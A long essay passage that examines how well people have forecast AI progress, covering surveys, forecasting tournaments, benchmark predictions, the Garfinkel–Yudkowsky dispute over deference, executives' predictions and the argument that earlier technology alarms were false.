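However, the comparison is unfair to the 2022 panel. Alexander graded it in 2023, and the earliest date it had given for any milestone was 2024, so the only errors he could find were milestones that arrived early. AI had met three of the nine early milestones before the survey began, which makes them embarrassing mistakes about the present rather than failed forecasts. That leaves six early arrivals among 29 milestones. If the panel had given each of the 29 a 10% chance of arriving by then, it should have expected about three. But ChatGPT met five of the six at once, so those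 five are close to a single surprise.

More seriously, the researchers could barely predict which milestones would come first. The correlation between the order they expected and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. They expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds before it met any other milestone, but it still hadn't done so in 2023. In the terms used for rain forecasts, their predictions had little resolution. Their average date might still have been useful to someone estimating how fast the whole field would move, but not to someone planning for a particular ability.

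Some answers also changed by decades between the surveys. From 2016 to 2022, the median date for AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved from 2051 to 2027, and the date for proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal moved from 2066 to 2037. Alexander treats these answers as outliers, which makes sense for measuring the typical shift. But they concern some of the hardest intellectual tasks on the list, so they are probably better evidence of changing expectations of AGI than the answers about folding laundry.

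Graders can also disagree about whether AI has met a milestone. Alexander's three judges agreed that a program called Pluribus played well enough to win the World Series of Poker because it had beaten a former champion. But the same article lists two other milestones as met in its table for the 2016 survey and as unmet in its table for the 2022 survey. These are building a 3D model from a video and transcribing speech in various accents as well as a human. The phrase "as well as a human" doesn't specify which human, how noisy the recording is or how many errors are acceptable.

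Experienced forecasters also find AI hard to predict. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. It compared the site's forecasts with a formula that uses only how often an event has happened before. The forecasts beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions but by only 0.88 on those about AI. AI may be harder to predict than other subjects, or Metaculus may have asked harder questions about it.

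### A tournament and a survey

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts and then tried to improve one another's with written arguments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* grades the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. Overall, the superforecasters and the specialists did about equally well.

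Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, language models scored much higher than participants had anticipated on three benchmarks, which test competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects and the understanding of long texts. AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which few participants had expected so soon. The two groups were equally accurate overall, so knowledge of AI seems to have helped with AI questions without making people better forecasters in general.

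The participants were unlucky in their timing, because the Forecasting Research Institute closed the forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. They might have done better if they could have revised their answers that winter, but people who make plans also have to act without knowing what surprises are coming.

Forecasters did better at predicting benchmark scores over a single year. At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, began asking people to predict the best scores AI would reach by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 respondents, who came mainly through the Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

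| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | AI research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecast for FrontierMath was almost exact, but the table makes it look harder than it was for some respondents. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24%, and the Digest added the new figure several weeks after opening the survey, so people who answered later had a much better starting point.

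The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Many respondents thought that companies would avoid reporting high scores on it because these would draw scrutiny. They may have misjudged the companies' behaviour rather than AI's abilities.

Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too optimistic, though flaws in the benchmark may partly explain why. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems, the ones that models often failed to solve. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59% of these had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so a model that solved all the others would have scored only about 84%. Epoch AI had doubted that flaws explained the shortfall, because it estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% and models had together solved 87% of the problems. But the audit also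 found that models had seen some of the problems during training, which could have helped them pass even a faulty test.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* suggests, based on recent benchmark results, that the median expert on its panel still substantially underestimates progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's median expert expected AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. People who underestimate next year's benchmark scores may well also expect AGI too late, but the dates are distant partly because the definition is so demanding.

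### Benchmark scores and real-world effects

The Digest's survey also asked about AI's effects, and the errors went in both directions. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many of them also assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it grew almost fivefold. Even from the right starting figure, their assumption would have given at most $19.2 billion.

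Respondents made the opposite mistake about public opinion, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did. Some of the higher forecasts assumed that job losses and safety worries would cause a sudden rise in concern. Epoch AI's reviewer compares this overestimate to the common complaint that technologists overrate the importance of their own technology.

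These unusually bullish respondents underestimated revenue, a real-world effect of AI, by almost half. The popular summary that AI's abilities keep surprising people while its usefulness disappoints them is therefore too simple. Revenue shows that customers will pay for AI, but not how much more work they get done with it. The AI 2027 team had been too optimistic about those productivity gains.

Three other questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in a given area. Respondents gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act on their own and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI says the respondents got the first two right and underestimated the third, but this treats 30% as a "no". If the questions were independent, respondents gave all three increases a combined probability of 0.60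 × 0.65 × 0.30, or 11.7%. They did about as well as someone who answered 50% to each question, which would give 12.5%. The outcomes depended on OpenAI's decisions as much as on its technology. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category.

A forecaster can be right about a technology and still misjudge what people will do with it. Luu's example is the futurist Patrick Dixon, who was roughly right that phone lines would become much cheaper. Dixon concluded that households would have many lines, although he also expected mobile phones to spread faster than they did. *Futurism's Track Record* similarly warns against assuming that a successful prototype will make commercial sense or become popular. Kott and Perconti avoided this problem by asking only whether a technology was ready, which may be one reason their hit rate was so high.

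Effects are also harder to forecast because there is less data to extrapolate from. AI companies publish benchmark scores with every new model, but reliable figures on productivity or misuse are scarce and appear late. Epoch AI suggests collecting more of this data. Until someone does, people will keep judging forecasters mainly on what is easiest to measure.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

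For AI to cause a catastrophe, the systems must be capable enough, they must have harmful aims or serve people who do, and everyone else must fail to stop them. Accurate benchmark forecasts support only the claim about capability.

How much that part matters depends on why someone doubts the danger. Suppose two sceptics both put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 at 1%. One thinks powerful AI has a 10% chance of arriving by then and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The other puts those chances at 80% and 1.25%. If rapid progress convinces both that powerful AI is almost certain to arrive by 2040, the first should raise her estimate of catastrophe to nearly 10%, but the second only to about 1.25%.

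The same reasoning applies to the Digest's respondents. Three-quarters of them gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform all human workers would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction. Their good benchmark forecasts don't confirm this, since someone who thought the chance was 0.1% could have forecast the same scores. The results don't even clearly favor one timeline over another. Respondents who expected such AI by 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest and were slightly less accurate, but the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

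Forecasters who succeed over one year may also not succeed over twenty. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, found that experts' accuracy on political and economic questions fell towards chance about five years out. Luu thinks forecasts of technology may stay accurate for longer, because they often depend only on whether a trend continues. By contrast, Tetlock's example of an event that nobody could have predicted is the Arab Spring, which a series of coincidences set off. Kahn and Wiener made the same distinction in 1967, when they wrote that long-term trends are much easier to project than complex sequences of unique events.

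Most forecasts of AI's capabilities extend trends, so a good record over the past year is a reason to trust someone's benchmark forecasts for the next one or two. It is a weaker reason to trust their date for AGI, because the trend may change before then. An AI catastrophe would be a unique event that depended on what particular companies and governments did, and no study has graded a long series of forecasts of that kind. Past success with elections therefore can't prove a superforecaster's estimate that the chance of extinction is far below 1%, just as past success with the FrontierMath benchmark can't prove a pessimist's estimate.

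## When a person's past predictions should affect trust

Few readers can check an argument about AI risk for themselves, so many ask whether the person making it has been right before. That is a sensible question for someone deciding how far to defer, or adopt an estimate because of who holds it. But a bad record can't refute an argument. If a forecaster who was badly wrong in 1999 now argues that AI companies can't tell what goals their models have, her critics have to show that the companies can, and her old mistake isn't evidence of that.

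The distinction is harder to apply when an argument ends in a number that nobody else can derive. A forecaster may give ten reasons for worry and then say that together they make catastrophe 95% likely. Readers can examine each reason, but the step from the reasons to 95% depends on her judgement, and her past predictions are evidence of how good that judgement is.

### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

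In spring 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay saying humanity was almost certain to lose to misaligned AI and could at best "die with dignity". Garfinkel thought many people, especially newcomers, were taking this on trust, and replied that June with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He worried that exaggerated fear would lead funders to neglect other risks, make people anxious and make the movement look like a cult. He recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and advised only against deferring to him more than to anyone else who was smart and had thought about AI risk for a long time. His own estimate of existential risk from misaligned AI this century was in the low-to-mid single digits, in percent.

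He gave six examples and labelled them cherry-picked. Two were clearly wrong. In an essay last revised in 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he apparently believed that his small institute could build an AI that would surpass humans "between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010".

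Three more examples concern claims that Yudkowsky's supporters still defend. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a small team in a basement using a few deep insights to build an AI that would rewrite itself and rapidly outgrow everyone. Garfinkel thought later progress counted against this because it relied on huge amounts of computation and data. He also thought Yudkowsky's early arguments had large gaps and didn't justify the roughly 50% chance of doom that Yudkowsky remembers holding at the time.

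The other disputed example is the "coherence argument". Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would keep paying a little to swap one for another, repeatedly ending up where they started. According to the argument, a very capable AI would avoid such traps and therefore behave as if it were pursuing a single consistent goal. Garfinkel thought that Yudkowsky had overestimated the argument's implications. His last example was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

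### Hand-picked failures and a young forecaster

Suppose two forecasters each make claims with 90% confidence, and the careful one is right 90% of the time while the rash one is right only 50% of the time. A claim picked at random is five times as likely to be false if it comes from the rash forecaster. But a critic who searches a hundred claims from each will find about ten failures by the careful forecaster and about fifty by the rash one, so he could list six failures for either.

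Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made this complaint in the comments, saying he could write a more damning post about any other central figure in effective altruism. Garfinkel had already answered that picking failures is fair when someone is highly respected and often points to his own successes. That seems right if the aim is only to correct a belief that the person is hardly ever wrong.

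Habryka also compared the nanotechnology example to digging up someone's school essays, and listed some of his own teenage beliefs, such as that the American economy was about to collapse because of government surveillance. He later added that part of the passage probably dated from 1996, when Yudkowsky was about 17. Garfinkel replied that teenagers with silly opinions don't usually found organisations to act on them. He also found the old prediction strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's current one, because in both, a new technology will very probably kill everyone soon. This makes the example relevant, but a forecast from the 1990s is weak evidence about how someone reasons decades later.

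Yudkowsky's early nanotechnology forecast would be stronger evidence against trusting him if he had learned nothing from it. He has disowned his early work and written a series of essays about his errors. Garfinkel said these essays mostly explain why he took so long to see that AI was dangerous, not why he had expected nanotechnology so early. Habryka then found a passage that he read as an admission that the young Yudkowsky had not known about cognitive biases or about spreading his guesses over a range of dates, which answers part of the complaint. Yudkowsky still believes the three disputed claims, so it would be unreasonable to expect him to call them errors.

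### Compared with whom?

Garfinkel didn't make any claim about his own record or compare Yudkowsky's with anyone else's. One commenter argued that such a comparison would favour Yudkowsky. In 1999, Yudkowsky called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself past human level, when most people dismissed the idea or thought it was far off. If such an AI arrives in 2030, his estimate will be off by ten years, while an estimate of 2100 will be off by seventy. But in the same sentence he predicted a nanotechnology war before 2015, and someone who expects every technology soon will look prescient about one of them despite being wrong about most.

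The debate with Hanson allows a more direct comparison, which commenters on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) tried to make. The safety researcher Paul Christiano thought Yudkowsky had clearly won on how far AI would advance, and called Hanson's method for reaching a timeline of 300 years "crazy". But he thought the basement scenario had aged badly, because AI projects now cost billions. Another commenter, Zack Davis, recalled Hanson's prediction that AI would learn to use CYC, a database of common-sense facts entered by hand, well before it could use ordinary human writing, whereas language models learned from ordinary writing first.

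Habryka argued that a group of ten could still compete, saying that OpenAI had perhaps 30 employees when it released GPT-2. Ten months later, Davis counted about 290 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka agreed that this was evidence against his view and said he had already moved away from it over the past year. A reader deciding whom to trust should count this reply as part of his record and give him some credit for it.

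Davis warned that none of this amounts to a forecasting record. Neither debater had predicted these events, and people can easily convince themselves afterwards that what happened was less surprising under their own worldview than under the other side's.

### Being first and being right

Richard Ngo objected to Garfinkel's whole method. He argued that most researchers with no embarrassing predictions have never made a big claim, and that anyone who opens up a new field will have a mixed track record. Yudkowsky took AI risk seriously when almost nobody else did, and much of effective altruism has since moved towards his views. Ngo considered that much stronger evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list.

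Garfinkel replied with the analogy of someone who said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their own estimates, though not nearly to 50%. Their move towards his view doesn't show that 50% was ever reasonable. If the evidence moved everyone else from 1% to 5%, he noticed a danger they had underrated, but his estimate was still ten times too high. A forecaster's originality is a good reason to read his work, but a much weaker reason to adopt his estimates.

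How much a forecaster's exact probabilities matter depends on what the reader has to decide. Ngo thought deference mainly helps people choose which ideas to take seriously. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, answered that funders need probabilities. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would end humanity makes a lasting difference in only one possible future in 10,000, compared with half of them if the chance is 50%. Shah had only heard second-hand that Yudkowsky's estimate was 99.99%. Ngo guessed it was really around 95%, which would leave one future in 20 where preventing the pandemic makes a lasting difference.

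Ngo proposed instead giving each worldview a share of the money, to be spent on what matters most according to that worldview, so that no single probability decides everything. This would protect pandemic research from one pessimist's estimate. Track records would still matter, because someone has to set the shares. Shah pointed out that raising a worldview's share from 10% to 20% doubles its budget.

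Garfinkel later conceded that the post hadn't properly supported its main claim about deference, because he had never weighed Yudkowsky's failures against his expertise. He said he should have explained how he chose the examples, which were the ones that came to mind after he read a lot of old material. He also considered dropping the coherence argument, because Shah, whose critique he had relied on, said he objected to only one version of it.

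Garfinkel still held that the record suggests a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He had found such a prediction at each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but Habryka correctly pointed out that the two clear misses come from the same early stage, so the list alone is fairly weak evidence of a lasting habit. However, Ngo also saw a good case that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, and a commenter who ranked Yudkowsky among the ten best people to defer to on AI risk said the same more strongly. A newcomer therefore has little reason to adopt Yudkowsky's probability of doom, though there is still good reason to study his arguments.

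### Boasts, bets and a gold medal

A month before Garfinkel's post, Jotto999 had accused Yudkowsky of claiming a great forecasting record without having any scored forecasts. Kokotajlo objected that Yudkowsky's quoted remarks did not go that far, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". But Kokotajlo agreed with much of the criticism. He said that Yudkowsky had barely any track record and that he himself didn't have much of one. He thought it reasonable for outsiders to defer to Metaculus over both of them.

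One of the disputed remarks mocked Metaculus for sharply shortening an AI forecast in May 2022, after DeepMind released Gato, a single model that could both play games and hold a conversation. Kokotajlo thought the mockery was fair because Gato only combined methods already public. But David Johnston, who had forecast on that question, said he had doubted whether anyone would bother to build one system for such an odd mixture of tasks. Gato removed that doubt, so he moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026. The forecasters may have understood the technology well and been unsure only about what researchers would choose to build.

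Yudkowsky has said that he avoids naming years because his stated probabilities might be worse than his intuitions. That may be true, but then nobody can use his intuitions to show that he forecasts well. Critics also can't use his remarks to show that he forecasts badly if those remarks are too vague to score.

Yudkowsky has made a few clearer predictions. In late 2021 he and Christiano discussed whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16%, and Christiano about 8%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of at least two, so a reader who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky's view of AI progress about twice as much as Christiano's. This is only a small success for Yudkowsky, since both men had thought the event unlikely, and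 it is almost no evidence about whether AI will kill people.

His bet with Caplan is about exactly that, but it reveals less about his beliefs than its even odds suggest. Caplan paid him $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't wiped out humanity by 1 January 2030. Because Yudkowsky has the money in the meantime, the bet is also a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who needed a loan might accept those terms without expecting the world to end. The bet is still open, and only Caplan can collect any more money from it.

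Yudkowsky also remarked in 2022 that a child conceived then had a fair chance of living to see kindergarten. Such a child will start kindergarten in about 2028. If these children are alive then, the outcome he gave a fair chance will have happened, though some people will probably quote the remark as a failed prophecy. The remark can't be scored because he didn't say how large a chance he meant.

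### Hinton, Marcus and the executives

Critics of Hinton's warnings often quote his remark at a 2016 Toronto conference that "People should stop training radiologists now." He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then said it might take ten. Ten years have passed, and hospitals are still training and hiring radiologists. AI does help to read scans. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

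That defence is half convincing. His forecast was about reading images, but his career advice assumed that a machine that reads scans well can replace a doctor who also does many other things. The mistake is a reason to be careful when Hinton moves from what AI can do to what will happen in the world, as he does when he talks about extinction. But anyone who quotes only this prediction is picking failures too, since Hinton also worked on neural networks for decades while most of his field thought they were a dead end.

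Marcus wrote in 2018 that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach AGI, and in March 2022 he published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". ChatGPT came out that November, and deep-learning systems have improved greatly since. The title was wrong as a description of the next four years, but it included no date or test, so Marcus can say he meant unreliability, which is still a problem. The 2018 claim is also unsettled. Today's systems run code and use other software tools, which Marcus can count as the supplement, while his opponents can count tool use as a skill the systems acquired through deep learning.

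He does better when his predictions are specific. In 2025 he predicted that, by the end of that year, no single system would solve more than four tasks from a list he had agreed on with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Taylor graded this correct in *2025 in AI predictions*. He also predicted that home robots would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026, which is nearly over.

Taylor collected predictions by company leaders as well.

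| Who | When | Prediction | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2024 | AI will "probably be smarter than any single human next year" | Taylor: mostly false |
| Elon Musk | 2025 | superintelligence may come this year, or else "next year for sure" | due by the end of 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | in three to six months, AI is "writing 90 percent of the code" | Taylor: false in the relevant sense |
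| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | 2025 | AI acts over "infinitely long time horizons" by the end of next year | due by the end of 2026 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 2025 | "a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years" | open until 2028 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2025 | AGI will "probably get developed during this president's term" | open until January 2029 |

These records deserve different responses. Musk promised something close to superintelligence "next year" in 2024 and again in 2025, so his next use of the phrase should carry little weight. Amodei was too early, but he may not have been far off. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, eight months after his deadline. But that is one company's figure about itself, and other firms may be far behind. Unlike Musk, Legg has kept the same date, 2028, for more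 than a decade. Altman's prediction contradicts Marcus's claim that AGI is not coming in Trump's second term. If they can agree on what counts as AGI, it will be clear by the end of that term in January 2029 which of them was wrong.

Musk, Amodei and Altman run companies that need investors, which is a reason to discount their optimism even before checking their records. But the list can't show that people in general expect too much of AI, because, as Taylor points out, those who make striking predictions about the next year tend to think AI will be impressive. Taylor, by contrast, predicted that AI would probably still fail at some puzzles like writing a sentence with a set pattern of repeated words, and marked that prediction false for underestimating progress.

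### Has the AI risk community earned more trust?

The journalist Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference in 2015 and wrote in *Vox* that he worried speculation about AI was distracting the movement from the world's poorest people. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he calls this a serious error. The people he met at the conference included Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, Amanda Askell, who shaped the character of its model Claude, and Shlegeris, who now leads a safety research group. Unlike him, they were open to the idea that AI might soon matter enormously. He now trusts their community "much, much more".

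Matthews is surely right about the main point. In the summer of 2015, OpenAI didn't exist and nobody had invented the Transformer, but the people worried about AI risk took seriously a technology that banks, insurers and most computer scientists ignored. Matthews had assumed that such institutions would react if the danger were real, and he has dropped that assumption. The institutions may have had no better information than he did.

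Matthews's evidence about the community is weaker because of how he chose it. He says he doesn't remember everyone he met at the conference, and the three people he names have since become prominent. If another guest devoted her career to a theory of AI that produced nothing useful, he would have less reason to remember her. By his own account, Askell and Shlegeris weren't working full-time on AI safety at the time. He could still be right, but he isn't a neutral judge, because he works for Open Philanthropy (since renamed), which has funded much of the community.

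As recent examples, Matthews cites Cotra and another forecaster, Peter Wildeford. At the end of 2024, both made very accurate predictions about AI in 2025, except that they expected too little revenue. Matthews says they were much closer than "the rest of us", but a fairer comparison would be with other people who followed AI closely and answered the same questions. The hundreds of people who answered the AI Digest's survey also came close on several benchmarks and guessed too low on revenue, so Cotra and Wildeford's accuracy may mainly show that following AI closely helps. Matthews also leaves out Cotra's 2020 median forecast of about 2050, which most people now consider too late.

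Matthews also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who projected in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. Matthews says the actual figure is on course to be $650 billion to $700 billion. Aschenbrenner's projection was therefore a fifth to a quarter too low, but probably much closer than the expectations of people who thought his report was absurd.

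As a counterexample, Matthews mentions the Extropians, a group of technological optimists in the 1990s whose predictions often went badly wrong. But the Extropians overlapped with the AI risk community. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did more than anyone to make AI risk a subject of study, were arguing about superintelligence on the Extropians' mailing list in 1998. The community's record looks excellent if it begins in 2015, but worse if it begins in the 1990s, because it then includes Yudkowsky's expectation of nanotechnology by 2010.

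Most of the successful predictions Matthews lists are about how capable, important or expensive AI would become. Forecasts of harm have less of a track record. Brundage wrote in 2025 that AI capable of causing a very serious incident, with hundreds of deaths or billions in damage, seemed to be coming that year. Taylor graded this "likely false", but that grade is uncertain because a dangerous capability can exist before anyone uses it.

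Matthews still doubts that AI will make the economy grow by 30% a year, but he says he will now listen to people who make such claims, where he once dismissed them. He doesn't ask readers to adopt anyone's probability of doom. The record he describes is good enough to justify listening, but it doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is, because the community he trusts includes both Garfinkel, who put the risk in the low-to-mid single digits, and Yudkowsky, who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed.

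## The argument that earlier alarms were false

At a conference in late 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo explained why she wasn't worried that AI would destroy humanity. "Everything from trains to electricity was considered the end of the world," she said. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has likewise compared fears of AI to old fears of coffee. Neither comparison depends on how AI works or how fast it is improving. Both judge warnings about AI by what became of warnings about other things. Written out in full, the argument is:

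1. People have often predicted that a new technology would cause disaster.
2. Those predictions turned out to be false.
3. Warnings about AI are predictions of the same kind.
4. Warnings about AI therefore deserve little belief.

### What became of the old fears

People have long feared new technology, but few expected it to end the world. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), the writer Ben Landau-Taylor, who is himself sceptical of AI doom, finds no popular fear of that kind during the Industrial Revolution or in the decades after 1860, when trains and electric light changed city life. Some Victorian intellectuals thought industry would collapse when the coal ran out, but the public took little notice. Doctors did warn of "railway madness", a form of insanity they wrongly blamed on the speed and jolting of trains, but they feared for passengers rather than for humanity.

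Landau-Taylor dates the first popular fear of a technological apocalypse to the years after the First World War. In 1932 the politician Stanley Baldwin told the British parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attack. Aircraft did devastate cities in the Second World War, but European civilisation survived. The war killed about 7% of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War three centuries earlier. Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations in about a decade.

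Many other warnings correctly predicted a harm but misjudged its size. The blogger algon33 argued in October 2025 that people now mocked for such warnings were often correct. Books did make people worse at memorising poems, machines put textile workers out of work, and coffee houses became meeting places for revolutionaries. algon33 conceded that the critics got many details wrong and that most of these inventions were worth having anyway.

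Readers objected that these examples were cherry-picked. People also wrongly warned that Dungeons & Dragons would turn its players into satanists. But LeCun's coffee example is just as cherry-picked. Scott Alexander has written two essays against the argument from false alarms. In the first, he points out that everyone already knew at least one alarm in history had been false, so we learn almost nothing when someone goes looking for a false alarm and finds one. He lists dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin.

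Alexander also admits that his own side uses this type of argument. He had liked Stuart Russell's story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but one case is very weak evidence that the experts who doubt superintelligence are wrong.

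To test the argument properly, someone would have to collect warnings without knowing how they turned out. They could, for example, grade every warning about a new technology that a few newspapers printed between 1900 and 1980. Neither side has offered such a list. The studies of technology forecasts, which found hit rates from 3% to 76%, mostly graded predictions of what people would invent rather than what harm the inventions would do.

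### Choosing what to compare AI with

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases, so a forecaster who wants one first has to decide which cases are similar. Those cases are the reference class, and each of the three writers uses a different one.

| Reference class | Cases | How many came true | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular fears that technology would destroy civilisation | interwar weapons, atomic blasts, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, global warming | 0 of 8 | Palladium |
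| Fears that an invention would damage a way of life | books, textile machines, coffee houses, television | 4 of 4, at least in part | algon33 |
| Dangerous products that people took too lightly | tobacco, leaded petrol, OxyContin | 3 of 3 | Alexander |

The last row has a perfect score because Alexander looked for cases of real harm, so it doesn't show how often warnings come true. He uses it only to show that anyone can make the opposite list.

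The top row looks like the best match for warnings of human extinction. None of its eight predicted civilisation-ending disasters has happened, but with so few cases, the estimated risk depends more on the starting assumption than on the record. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating a probability from a short record, starts from even odds, which favours the alarm. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the cases, so no successes in eight gives 1/10, or 10%. That is about the risk that Evan Hubinger gave for the next decade, a figure many people thought was absurd. Someone who starts out thinking that such alarms come true once in a thousand times will still think so after eight failures.

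Some of the eight were also never tested. The fears about atomic blasts, fallout and nuclear winter concerned the effects of a nuclear war, which hasn't happened. People who thought such a war was bound to happen within a few decades were wrong, but that doesn't mean they were wrong about its effects. Landau-Taylor thinks they were, and argues that soot from burning cities would clear much faster than nuclear winter models assumed. The strength of that technical argument doesn't depend on whether earlier alarms were false.

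Expert opinion is another reason to doubt that all these alarms belong together. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he feared it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly said it was safe. No such consensus exists about AI, and some of the field's most cited researchers are among those warning about it. Expert support should make people take an alarm more seriously, but it has also accompanied false alarms. Eminent scientists supported several of the alarms on Landau-Taylor's list, and Szilard himself popularised the idea of a bomb that could poison the whole planet with fallout.

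Landau-Taylor finds a pattern in how these fears spread. Scholars show that some process would be catastrophic if it went far enough. Some of them then describe how this could happen within a decade or two, using weaker arguments but adding careful caveats. Activists and journalists drop the caveats, and the public stays afraid for twenty or thirty years before losing interest. He thinks the mistake always lies in the step from "possible" to "soon", and that AI warnings repeat it.

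The pattern is a good reason to examine that step closely, but people would probably spread a true warning in much the same way. The claim that AI would advance quickly also has the best record so far of any part of the AI story. Most forecasters whose predictions have been graded underestimated progress on benchmarks. Landau-Taylor himself says that each prediction of an apocalypse must be judged on its technical merits, so his history doesn't justify dismissing the AI warnings without reading them.

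### Repeated warnings about a growing danger

Alexander's second essay, *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, is about people who repeat the same warning. In its example, a patient wants to take an experimental drug, and his doctor says that 100 mg may not be safe. The doctor later says the same about 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient takes each dose and is fine. The doctor has said only that nobody knows whether these doses would kill him, but the patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

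The more confident a warning was, the more trust it should lose when the predicted event doesn't happen. Alexander's example is the fear that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if America sent Ukraine more advanced arms. Suppose we start with two equally plausible theories, one that puts the chance of a nuclear attack at 2% for each new type of weapon and one that puts it at zero. After three new types and no attack, the probability of the first theory falls only from 50% to 48.5%. If that theory had put the chance at 90% each time, its probability would fall to about 0.1%.

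Alexander says he made this mistake himself about Joe Biden. Republicans had said in 2020 and 2022 that Biden had dementia, and Biden's public performances seemed to prove them wrong, so Alexander ignored them in 2024. But he estimates that a man of Biden's age has about a 4% chance of developing dementia each year, so there was about an 8% chance that Biden had developed it in the two years since Alexander last thought about the question, however dishonest the earlier accusations were.

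This reasoning works only for dangers that grow. Alexander gives the contrasting example of a pundit who says before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. That outcome doesn't become more likely with each election, so her failed predictions should count against her. He likens AI to the drug because AI keeps getting more powerful. He would be surprised if AI in the year 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists.

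Alexander's argument shows that a run of safe models doesn't prove the next one safe. That is hard to dispute, but it is a much weaker claim than the one people are arguing about, and it doesn't make an eventual catastrophe certain. Every drug is lethal at some dose, but AI may not take over at any level of ability, because someone may learn to control it first. People can also get better at handling AI as they use it, whereas a patient who survives 500 mg learns nothing that would help him survive 1,000.

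### GPT-2

GPT-2 is the false alarm people bring up most often in debates about AI. OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019 but withheld the full version, and many people remember the company saying the model was too dangerous to release. The Decoder's 2026 article *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* attributes those words to OpenAI in quotation marks.

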